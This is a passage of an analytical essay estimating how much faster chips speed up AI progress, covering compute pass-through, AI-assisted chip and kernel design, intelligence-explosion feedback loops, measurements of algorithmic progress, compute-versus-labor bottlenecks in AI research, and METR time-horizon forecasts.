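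The total stock of chips in data centers improves more slowly, at a rate that depends on how fast the stock is growing. Suppose companies own 100 units of compute and would normally buy another 150 next year, growing their total 2.5-fold. A new chip that provides twice the compute for the same money would let them buy 300 units instead, giving them 400 after a year rather than 250, or 60% more. If the growth continued, the gain would reach 84% after two years. In an industry growing by only 25% a year, the same chip would add 20% in the first year, because most of the compute would still come from old machines.

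The current boom therefore makes pass-through unusually quick. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and companies had bought a large part of them within the previous year. An electricity shortage would change the calculation, but it would also give companies a reason to switch off old chips early and use the power for new ones.

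Developers can put their newest chips together in one place, so frontier training doesn't depend on the average chip improving. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The leading AI supercomputers have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019.

### AI that helps design chips

AI already helps improve hardware. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method for chip layout that Google later named AlphaChip. Engineers have to decide where a chip's large blocks go before they can wire it up, and a poor arrangement makes the wires longer, so the chip is slower and uses more power. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time, then learns from a score based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they are. The Google team reported that in under six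 hours it could produce a layout as good as or better than one that took human engineers months.

Other chip designers disputed this. In 2023 a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and compared it with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a much older technique that tries random changes and keeps most of those that help. Both usually did better than the rebuilt method. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's team had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, did not retract it and published an addendum in 2024.

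Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs, so the method evidently works well enough for real products. It is harder to know whether it beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't repeat a comparison on Google's private designs. The gains Google reports are modest. AlphaChip's layouts had wires about 3% shorter than layouts by Google's engineers in one TPU generation and about 6% shorter in a later one. Even if 6% shorter wires made the whole chip 6% faster, a generous assumption, that would equal two months of ordinary progress at 41% a year.

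Saving time could matter more than producing better layouts. If a new generation takes 24 months and AI cuts that to 22 every time, with the same improvement per generation, growth in chip speed rises from 41% to about 45% a year. This works only if layout is the only thing holding up each generation. If the engineers are also waiting for a factory to get a new process working, saving two months on layout may make no difference.

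### AI that writes code for chips

AI can also get more computation out of chips that companies already own. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. The programs it worked on included kernels, which are low-level programs that tell a chip how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two large tables of numbers.

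AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel used in training Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so Amdahl's law again limited the overall gain. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to build into a future TPU.

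For comparison, chip speed improves by 1% about every 11 days, so it would take about 35 separate 1% gains to match a typical year of improvement in chips. Each gain is very small, but people can use it without waiting for a factory, and an AI system can look for hundreds of them.

By 2026 AI was also helping engineers bring new chips into service. A chip with excellent specifications can perform badly until engineers have written good software for it, and this has long protected Nvidia from competitors. OpenAI's engineers used coding agents to help write this software for Jalapeño. If agents make such software cheap to write, buyers can switch to whichever chip offers the most compute for the money, and chipmakers will find it harder to keep the gains for themselves. AI would then raise pass-through without improving any chip. Some of the 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents may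 also come from AI-written code, but Epoch AI's headline figures don't show how much.

### Three feedback loops

These examples are small, but they form part of a possible loop in which better AI improves hardware and better hardware improves AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research institute Forethought, distinguish three such loops by what the AI improves. Each comes with a delay before an improvement can feed into the next one:

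| Loop | What AI does | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model, much less for changes made after training |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips |
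| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory |

AlphaChip belongs to the chip technology loop, but AlphaEvolve's kernels belong to the software loop because they speed up existing chips.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last. AI companies can record their own researchers' work and use it as training data, but much chipmaking knowledge belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on from person to person. Testing a new chipmaking idea often requires a physical experiment, and chip production also needs capable robots.

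A closed feedback loop makes progress accelerate only if the returns to the AI's research are high enough. Let r be the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and doubling performance doubles the AI labor, then each doubling of performance takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1. For example, each takes 0.71 times as long as the last when r = 2, and 1.19 times as long when r = 0.8.

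Davidson and colleagues cite historical data in which doubling all the inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings of chip performance per dollar. They expect smaller gains in future, because AI would at first add only more thinking, not more laboratories or test equipment, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. They still give the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 50% for software and 80% for chip production. The chance rises to 75% for software and chip technology together, and to 90% for all three loops. They call these estimates very rough, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

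The formula also leaves out the delays in the table. A loop that takes nine months to turn a design into a large stock of chips can't repeat every month, however good the research becomes. Davidson and colleagues think AI would eventually shorten these delays too, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories. But the first improvements would have to go through existing factories.

If the loop does get going, chips have a lot of room to improve. Davidson and colleagues estimate that they could become about 100 times better with the current approach to making them, and about a million times better before reaching a physical limit on how little energy ordinary computing can use. At 41% a year, a hundredfold improvement would take 13 years. More chip production on Earth could add another factor of 100,000.

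The delay in the chip technology loop varies with the kind of improvement. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but a better chipmaking machine has to be built and installed before it can be used. Producing the chips in quantity takes longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would need about a year to make as many new chips as already exist, based on Nvidia's revenue, which had been doubling about every 12 months.

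A frontier developer might not have to wait that long, because it could take a larger share of the new chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If new chips added 50% to the world's compute and a developer's share of the total rose from 10% to 20%, its own compute would triple.

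## How much of AI progress depends on computing power?

A developer that triples its compute will train better models, but its models would have improved anyway, because its researchers also find better methods and data. If better methods and data accounted for nearly all AI progress, premise 3 would be weak, and faster chips would bring dangerous capabilities only slightly sooner. But researchers also use compute to find these improvements, so it contributes to them indirectly.

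### Dividing the credit

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers usually work out how much of the improvement in models extra compute can explain, and attribute the rest to better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They began with the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues and let both avoidable terms shrink over time:

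L = E + (A/Nᵅ) × e^(−at) + (B/Dᵝ) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods reduce the loss. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same number of parameters and amount of training text, the formula attributes the whole difference to algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Between 2014 and 2023, progress at that rate had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. Developers also increased the compute they actually used about a million times. On a logarithmic scale, this increase in actual compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth.

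They also divided credit for the improvement in performance between compute and algorithms, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among causes that work together. Suppose more compute alone would lower the loss by 0.5, better algorithms alone by 0.2, and both together by 0.6. Compute contributes 0.5 if it is added before the better algorithms and 0.4 if it is added after. Its credit is the average, 0.45, or 75% of the total, and algorithms get the other 0.15. For real models, they credited compute with 60% to 95% of the improvement.

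However, better methods and bigger training runs arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. Ho and colleagues also noted that they never directly observed a saving of even 10,000-fold, let alone 22,000-fold. They suspected that some methods help large models much more than small ones.

### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by training small models with and without individual inventions. They calculated each invention's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute a developer would need to get the same result without it. Most of the inventions gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

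That total includes the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolating this trend, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the advantage was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023, even with an early version of the Transformer.

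A small difference between two loss curves can produce this effect. Let C be training compute, and suppose the avoidable loss falls in proportion to C⁻⁰·¹⁰ for one design and C⁻⁰·⁰⁸ for another. To match the first design trained with compute C, the second needs compute proportional to C¹·²⁵, so the first design's compute advantage grows in proportion to C⁰·²⁵. If developers increase their compute 100-fold, the advantage grows 3.2-fold without any new invention. The usual accounting would still attribute a fifth of the progress to algorithms.

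The 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training text also helped more at larger scales, and by 2023 it provided a 3.7-fold gain. Together with the Transformer, it accounts for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the inventions of the period combined provided only about a 20-fold gain.

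The measured pace of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a "mixture of experts", a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. As compute grows, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold, which by that standard is no progress.

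Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far less effort finding the best way to scale up LSTMs than they have for Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two curves 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the gain.

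Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* later found supporting evidence in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. With data and model size held fixed, algorithms improved about 1.6-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8-fold. None of the contest's inventions clearly became more effective at larger scale. Algorithms can therefore improve without larger training runs, but apparently more slowly.

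### What scale-dependence means for hardware

Much of what looks like algorithmic progress would not have happened without more compute, so anyone estimating how AI would have progressed on slower hardware can't subtract the lost compute and keep all the algorithmic gains. This dependence doesn't make the next doubling of compute worth more than the scaling laws indicate, because developers measured those laws on Transformers, so the curves already include the Transformer's advantage.

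Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling only A leaves capability at 10,000, because developers lack the compute to exploit the better algorithms. Doubling only T raises it to 20,000. If A had already reached 200, doubling T from 100 would raise capability from 10,000 to 40,000. Under the usual assumption that capability is A × T, doubling compute always doubles capability.

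Researchers with little compute could also overlook good ideas. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little, but it became important as models grew. Josephson's team found that three methods that help at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain on a small model, whereas published estimates of the Transformer's gain at large scale were 10- to 50-fold.

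Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though the world could run fewer experiments at the size of the largest models. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. Both could be right, since the experiments a company needs may be smaller than its largest model but still far bigger than a university can afford.

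Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility, which would make hardware less important. Researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they expected to have large amounts of compute. If compute had stayed fixed, they would have looked for different methods, and might have found some. We can't tell from history how many they would have found, because compute never stopped growing.

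### Better data

Some of the progress came from better training text. To measure how much, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply fully, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

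In 2019 the text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web and used a trained classifier to pick out text that would improve a model. Finding such text takes compute, because the surest way to judge collections is to train a model on each and compare the models. Some of the gain from data therefore comes indirectly from hardware.

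The result may not hold for large models. The largest runs used less than a thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues took as typical for 2023. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that better recipes helped mainly by preventing the failures that come with size, which made large training runs possible. If so, better recipes are mostly a way to use more compute, and a test on small models would miss most of their value.

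Gundlach doubts that the text itself contributed so much. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and using more text would have been more efficient. Gundlach suspects that improving the quality of a fixed amount of text increased efficiency two- to fourfold over a similar period.

### Counting the same gain twice

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on large language models (LLMs), argues that the fast estimates are misleading. It puts the improvement in the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the 2022 correction. It attributes the eight-month halving time largely to the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues found.

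Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has claimed that algorithmic progress was running at about fourfold a year. The essay suggests that this figure may count some hardware gains twice. Suppose a company gets 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and utilization falls to 40% because the connections between them can't keep up. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, the company could call their work a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% utilization would be counting that gain twice. Double-counting can also happen when a new chip is faster with lower-precision numbers and programmers find a way to train models with them.

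The author admits to having no experience of training language models, while Amodei has a great deal. But the double-counting argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge, and it suggests that some of what companies call algorithmic progress belongs to hardware. Some of the progress credited to hardware also belongs to the engineers, since the new chips would have been less useful without them.

As a check, the essay uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run in 2019. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips and 8-fold from better data. Cheaper hardware would then account for 28% of the saving on a logarithmic scale. These factors are guesses that fit the total, and other combinations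 would fit it too.

The following table compares the estimates. The last column assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Compute's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithm since 2018 | 1.3-fold | 86% |
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.6-fold | 77% |
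| Patel and Han | Recipes and data, small models | 1.9-fold | 72% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods at the scale of leading models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 61% |
| Highest estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | All stages of training | 10-fold | 41% |

The estimates cover different periods and parts of the work, so the table can't show which is right. But compute accounts for most of the growth in every row except the last. That row includes the later stages of training, which produced much of the recent progress.

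Faster chips have supplied 27% of the growth in compute for large training runs since 2018. At that share, they directly account for only 11% to 23% of the growth in effective compute. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out methods that work only at scale and the experiments that researchers ran on those chips.

### Is research short of compute or of researchers?

Experiments take up most of the compute that companies spend on research and development. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, OpenAI used about 10% of this compute on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. The proportions at Chinese companies were similar. OpenAI's researchers also had other work ready when chips became free in August 2026. But researchers can want more chips without being slowed much by the lack of them. It would be more useful to know how much faster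 research would go with twice the compute and the same staff.

Economists answer questions like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Let K be the compute available for research, L the labor, and F the resulting research effort. The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

F = Kᵞ × L¹⁻ᵞ

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how important compute is. If γ is 0.5, doubling labor at fixed compute multiplies research effort by 2⁰·⁵, or 1.41. Each additional unit of labor increases research effort, but by less than the one before.

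The constant-elasticity function is more flexible:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and a clever enough team can make progress with few experiments. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either slows research. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so doubling labor multiplies research effort by 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33.

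The choice of σ matters little for a doubling but a great deal for larger changes. In this table γ is 0.5 and compute stays fixed:

| Labor multiplied by | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of added labor can more than double research effort, because compute limits the number of experiments. This matters once AI systems can do research, since a company might then have 100 times as much labor as before. With that much labor, a chip that doubled the compute for experiments would raise research effort by 98% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by only 8% if it is 2. Faster hardware could therefore become much more valuable to research or nearly irrelevant to it, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well.

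Earlier writers had little evidence about σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a σ of 1 for compute and scientists. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI argument that used an estimate of 0.7 for how readily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 would let unlimited labor speed up research about fivefold. AI research may differ from manufacturing, though, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for it.

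### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, researchers became much more expensive relative to a unit of compute. If compute can easily replace labor, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. The size of the response gives σ, because a 1% rise in the price of labor relative to compute should raise compute per employee by σ%.

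When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in FLOP, they got a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

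The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models take 100 times as many FLOP to train, an experiment at that size costs ten times as much. If wages also double, compute has become cheaper relative to researchers, but large experiments have become more expensive. The companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. In the first version, they seem to be switching to the cheaper input, while in the second they seem to be paying more for something they can't do without.

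Which version is better depends on whether researchers can reliably predict results in large models from small experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and they may get better at it. But they would miss an invention like multi-query attention if they judged it only by its results on small models.

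The data also have serious flaws. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, this would do little harm, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially doubtful, as Whitfill and Wu point out, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments never changes in their data. The first depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labor mild complements.

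These results are too weak to favor either answer. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call them inconclusive.

### What experiments cost

A company's budget also gives evidence of how much its research depends on compute. If the company divides its money well between compute and staff, the last dollar spent on each should bring the same benefit. Cunningham and colleagues show that the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of either input then equals that input's share of spending. For example, if a company spends 60% of its research budget on compute for experiments, 1% more of that compute gives it 0.6% more research effort. This holds for any value of σ, but only for small changes.

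*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models OpenAI's research effort as a Cobb-Douglas function of research compute and staff, with a compute exponent of about 0.67. Doubling research compute would then increase research effort by 59%, compared with 26% for doubling staff.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study of research costs in July 2026. It examined the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. They had spent an average of about 24 hours on each of six records, and each had paid $3,000 to $4,000 for computing across all their work. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, a typical record cost about $3,600 in labor and about $300 in computing. One of them told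 METR that they had been limited by ideas, not compute.

METR then gave six AI models the same task, with 32 chips each and budgets of up to $10,000. The best two cut the training time by about 1.5% and 1%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost.

This result may overstate how much more compute AI researchers need than human ones. METR warned that its set-up was probably inefficient. The agents had constant access to all the chips and ran many experiments, and METR expected a better design to lower the cost considerably. Cheap labor also raises the share spent on compute, even if nobody runs any extra experiments. If an agent could do the human's $3,600 of work for $100 and still used $300 of computing, experiments would make up 75% of the cost instead of 8%. A high share of spending on compute therefore doesn't prove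 that more chips would speed up the work much.

The speedrun is also an unusually easy case for researchers with few chips, because each trial takes about two minutes. Testing a new way to train a leading model can take weeks and thousands of chips. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the need to run experiments would limit progress even if AI supplied abundant labor. They also thought AI could learn much more from the same compute by designing experiments better, catching subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early. They guessed that AI might make overall progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

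### When compute supplies the labor too

Compute and research labor are becoming less distinct, so it makes less sense to ask which of the two AI research is short of. An AI agent runs on chips, so a company can use the same hardware to perform experiments or to supply labor. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

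Faster chips are more valuable when AI agents do some of the research. If people do all of it, doubling a company's compute doubles its experiments but adds no labor, and research effort rises by 41% in the Cobb-Douglas example. If agents do all of it, doubling compute also doubles the labor, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. AI research currently falls somewhere between these cases.

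Twice the effort would probably bring less than twice the progress. Agents can duplicate each other's work, and good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and running more experiments at once doesn't shorten that wait.

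## How much sooner would advanced capabilities arrive?

To estimate how many months sooner a hardware gain would bring advanced capabilities, forecasters need a measure of capability that they can track over many years. They most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. AI agents then try each task six times. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and takes the task length where the curve crosses 50% as the horizon.

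An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might need much less time. A set of a thousand one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could split it.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, a growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year. Compute also grew at a steady exponential rate over this period. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, works out what would follow if the growth in compute caused the growth in horizons.

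### From compute growth to longer tasks

The model starts from two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and the algorithmic gain A:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Because A and C multiply each other, their growth rates add:

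growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth rates here are yearly changes in the natural logarithm, so something that doubles every year has a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69.

The second equation describes where better algorithms come from:

yearly change in A = k × A¹⁻ᵝ × E^λ

E is experiment compute and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is k × E^λ / Aᵝ. More experiments raise this rate, and past progress lowers it by using up the easier ideas. The rate settles down when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

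growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculate that algorithms get halfway to this steady rate within months, so they ignore the delay. They also assume that developers keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate, and the first equation becomes:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

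If γ, λ and β stay constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. The argument for a constant γ is that horizons and compute have both historically grown at steady rates, which could not have happened in this model if γ had been changing. A constant γ means that F is a power law, with Y proportional to (A × C)ᵞ.

The paper puts γ at about 0.45 and takes a λ/β of about 0.95 from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Ten times the compute would multiply the horizon by 2.8 if algorithms stayed the same, and by 7.7 once the extra experiments had improved the algorithms. With compute growing 3.5-fold a year, the formula predicts that horizons grow 3.0-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold that METR observed. Since γ and λ/β come from different data, this agreement is evidence for the model.

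The second equation does not include researchers, which implies that hiring more of them, or giving them AI assistants, would achieve nothing without more compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call this assumption plausible but say they chose it partly for simplicity. It also rules out a runaway process in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, they add human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption therefore makes little difference as long as the researchers are people, but AI researchers could multiply much faster.

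### A test on two families of models

If F is a power law, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Lines for families trained with different methods should have the same slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on other tests.

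This gave them 30 data points. After allowing for the different starting level of each combination of family and test, a single slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had less text for its size than the smaller ones. To correct for this, they used the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate how much compute a model with the ideal balance of size and training text would have needed to reach the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

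The fit is good, but the test covers only the first equation. It uses models built with the same methods, so it can't test the more doubtful half of the theory, that better methods come from compute alone. According to the paper, the evidence isn't decisive because it comes from only two model families and some of the flattening remains. A curve that bends slightly fits even better, with an R² of 0.972.

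Time horizons may also be an uneven measure of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A γ estimated partly from progress between 3 and 30 minutes could be wrong for longer tasks.

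### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute up to 2030. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and that total compute would keep growing after 2030 at the slower rate of the projection's last year. In their forecast, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

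AI would then complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. This delay is longer because AI reaches the higher success rate later, so more of the wait falls in the years when compute is growing slowly. For the same reason, a slowdown hardly affects milestones that AI will reach before 2028.

The delays are much longer if the curve bends slightly, because each further gain then takes more compute than the last. The ability to complete one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrives seven years later with the bend, compared with two years later without it. Thirty data points from two families are too few to distinguish these cases with any confidence.

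### What a better chip is worth in months

The same model can be run in reverse to ask what faster hardware would do. This is only an illustration, with simple round assumptions. Suppose the compute of large training runs keeps growing 4.17-fold a year, as Epoch AI found it had since 2018. Then a new chip unexpectedly doubles performance for the same money, and all of the gain reaches developers. The time saved is the time that compute would have taken to double anyway:

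ln 2 / ln 4.17 = 0.693 / 1.428 = 0.485 years, or about 5.8 months

The eventual lead doesn't depend on γ or λ/β, because both affect the old path and the new one equally. On the first day, developers have twice the compute but the same algorithms, which puts them only three months ahead if λ/β is 0.95. The lead then grows toward 5.8 months as the additional experiments produce better methods.

Even if the model is wrong about research, doubling a developer's compute today would bring advanced capabilities forward by at most 5.8 months. The developer would have the compute it would otherwise have had in 5.8 months, but not the ideas, data and staff it would have added by then, so it can't be better off than if it had waited. The limit is higher, and hardware surprises matter more, when compute is otherwise growing slowly. If electricity shortages held compute growth to 74% a year, as in the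 rough calculation from the IEA's projections, a doubling could bring capabilities forward by up to 15 months.

The estimate is lower if developers don't get the full benefit of a better chip. If a chip that is twice as good gives them only 60% more compute, advanced capabilities arrive at most four months sooner.

Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of how much compute researchers have. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate 3.5-fold from their own data, including the later stages of training, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. At threefold, the natural log of effective compute grows by ln 4.17 + ln 3, or 2.53, a year. The doubling saves 0.693/2.53 years, or 3.3 months. If all this progress is twice as fast, the same chip saves 1.6 months.

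A lasting change in the pace of hardware progress has a different effect, because it builds up. If chips improve 2.0-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold, compute grows 5.9-fold a year instead of 4.17-fold. A milestone that was four years away needs 4 × 1.428 = 5.71 units of logarithmic growth. At the new rate of 1.777 a year that takes 3.21 years, so the milestone comes about nine months sooner. The table gives the months saved under each assumption:

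| What drives progress | One-off doubling of chip performance | Yearly chip gains rise from 1.41 to 2.0, milestone four years away | The same rise, milestone one year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 5.8 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Compute, plus algorithms that improve threefold a year regardless | 3.3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| The same, with all progress twice as fast | 1.6 | 3 | 0.8 |

The lower two rows probably understate the effect of hardware, because algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, and any AI agents that speed up research also run on chips.

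Losing fewer months can be just as serious if less time remains. Suppose dangerous capabilities are 48 months away and a chip brings them 3.3 months closer. If everything ran twice as fast, they would be 24 months away and the chip would bring them 1.6 months closer. In both cases, the chip removes about 7% of the remaining time.

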